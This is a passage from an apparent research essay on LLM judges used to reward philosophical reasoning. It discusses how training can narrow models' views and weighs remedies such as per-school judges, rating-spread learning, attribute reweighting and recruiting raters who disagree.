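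A more ambitious reply is that developers can reward good arguments without rewarding particular conclusions. LMCA is designed to do this, and the approach has support among philosophers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts from the models, and 52 compared the verdicts with some reference standard. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range that thoughtful people could accept. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for grading the quality of a model's reasoning and its ability to work within different ethical frameworks. Radharapu and colleagues' judges often gave equal marks to well-made arguments on both sides, which suggests that a judge can do some of this.

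Even when a judge rewards arguments, views can narrow in two ways. First, some positions are easier to argue for than others, and training favours the position with the highest-scoring defences. Second, the types of argument may narrow. In Cooper and colleagues' example about utilitarianism, the infinity objection is harder to answer, but the trolley objection is more central. If a judge slightly overvalued arguments that are hard to dispute, the policy would learn to raise the infinity objection every time. Surveying the policy's conclusions would not reveal this problem.

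A third reply is that a model can present several views in one answer, in which case it doesn't matter if all of its answers are alike. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and five of the fifteen models produced most of these. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 in the whole sample and 1.9 among the answers that gave only one metaphor.

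Training will preserve balanced answers only if the judge scores them well. If the judge gives a survey of both sides 0.5 and a forceful one-sided answer 0.6, then at β = 0.05 training multiplies the odds of the one-sided answer relative to the survey by 7.4. Training the judge on LMCA does little to prevent this, because every item in LMCA is a critique that argues against a position, so the ratings include no examples of a fair survey. A project that aims for balanced answers needs expert ratings of such answers.

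### Keeping disagreement in the signal

Developers could fit or instruct one judge for each school of thought. In the example with the four experts, one school's judge would score view A at 0.8 and view B at 0.4, and the other's would score A at 0.4 and B at 0.8. If each school counts equally, both views average 0.6, and training doesn't change how often the model gives each one. Someone still has to decide which schools get a judge, and data can't settle that choice.

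Zheng and colleagues provide evidence that a model can judge according to a stated philosophy. They asked the ten models how a particular justice would decide a case, without naming the justice. The models were given either the facts and the legal question alone, or those plus a profile of the justice on the fourteen dimensions, which the models had drawn up from that justice's earlier opinions.

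| Share of predictions that were right | Justice sided with the Court | Justice dissented | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models nearly always gave the Court's answer, probably because they remembered it. Stating a philosophy more than quadrupled their success in predicting dissents, but they still got most dissents wrong. An LLM judge instructed to speak for a minority school may therefore often fall back on the majority's view. This result concerns predicted votes, and the study did not train a policy on such judges.

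Separate judges can also share blind spots, as the judges in Yue and Vance's panel did. Before relying on judges to represent rival schools of thought, a developer should check that the judges rank answers to the same question differently, and that members of each school agree their judge's ranking reflects the school's views.

#### Learning the spread of ratings

A judge could also learn how much experts disagree. The conceptual reasoning judge was trained on a bell curve centred on one mark. Where several experts have rated an item, the judge could be trained on all their marks instead. Experts gave the critique about the person born without legs 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and a judge that learned all four would put some probability on a low mark and more on a high one.

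That alone would change nothing in training, because the policy's reward would still be the average, 0.63. The reward has to reflect the spread as well. One way would be to treat two answers as tied, and reward them equally, whenever their scores differ by less than experts' scores typically differ on such items. Real differences in quality smaller than that would then go unrewarded too.

The evidence on whether judges can predict the spread of human ratings is encouraging but limited. Zheng and colleagues' models were less certain where annotators were split, even though they weren't trained for this. However, Jiang and colleagues found that model scores matched human ratings least well on answers that divided people. Training data is the larger obstacle, because most of LMCA's critiques have only one rating, which contains no information about disagreement. Collecting 25 expert ratings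 of one critique, the number Jiang and colleagues collected per item from ordinary annotators, would take two to six hours at the pace of LMCA's raters.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a signal from content moderation that takes less work to obtain. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a case, and if its verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. A training pipeline could do the same with paraphrased rubrics and have its experts focus on the prompts where the judge's verdicts differ. Some of those differences would be noise, though, and the check would miss a judge that resolves a contested term the same way under every paraphrase.

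#### Explicit priorities

Another approach separates the attributes a judge identifies in an answer from the weight it gives them. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, specificity and correctness. With two models excluded for severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and every judge with a consistent opinion rated the other more insightful.

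Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge, with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here d_k records which answer has more of attribute k, w_k is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A is more insightful (d = 1) and B is more specific (d = −1). If b is 0, a judge that gives insight a weight of 1.2 and specificity a weight of 0.8 has a total of 0.4 and prefers A 60 per cent of the time. Swapping the weights lowers that probability to 40 per cent.

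The weights can be refitted to new human or benchmark labels without changing the model. Refitting them raised the judges' average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges compared when there were 256 labels from each source, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four with the full training set.

Reweighting is useful for contested questions because it makes the priorities visible. A developer can fit a separate set of weights to the ratings from each school of thought and publish them, and critics can object to a particular weight. But weights fitted to a single set of labels still produce a single ranking, even when the priorities behind it are visible.

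The method also assumes that people who disagree perceive the same things. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5 per cent of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent and on whether the final answer was correct only 66.0 per cent. Philosophical disputes are often about whether a claim is correct, and changing the weights will not reconcile two raters who disagree about that.

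The number of judge calls is another limit. Comparing two answers takes 174 calls, one for each attribute in each order, so ranking a GRPO group of eight answers by comparing every pair would take 4,872. With six attributes, it would take 336.

#### Choosing raters who disagree

All of these methods depend on ratings from people who see the question differently. Zheng and colleagues built their collection around disagreement, using only cases with a dissent and choosing five opinions for the Court and five dissents for each of eleven justices. A model that always sided with the Court scores exactly 50 per cent on this balanced set, though it would look accurate on a random sample of judicial votes. They also kept all three annotators' labels instead of settling on one, so that later users can decide how to combine them. Each annotator needed more than an hour per case, or over 330 hours in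 all for 110 cases.

LMCA's raters ended their discussions with few wide differences. If that held for philosophers in general, a judge fitted to one person's marks would lose few legitimate views, but LMCA's raters were not drawn from rival schools. Developers could test this by asking committed utilitarians and committed opponents of utilitarianism to rate the same hundred critiques, covering both sides of the question, before any discussion. If the marks differ no more between the camps than within them, one judge can serve both. If each camp gives higher marks to critiques that favour its own side, the developers need a judge for each camp, because the average of the two camps' marks would depend on how many raters they had hired from each.
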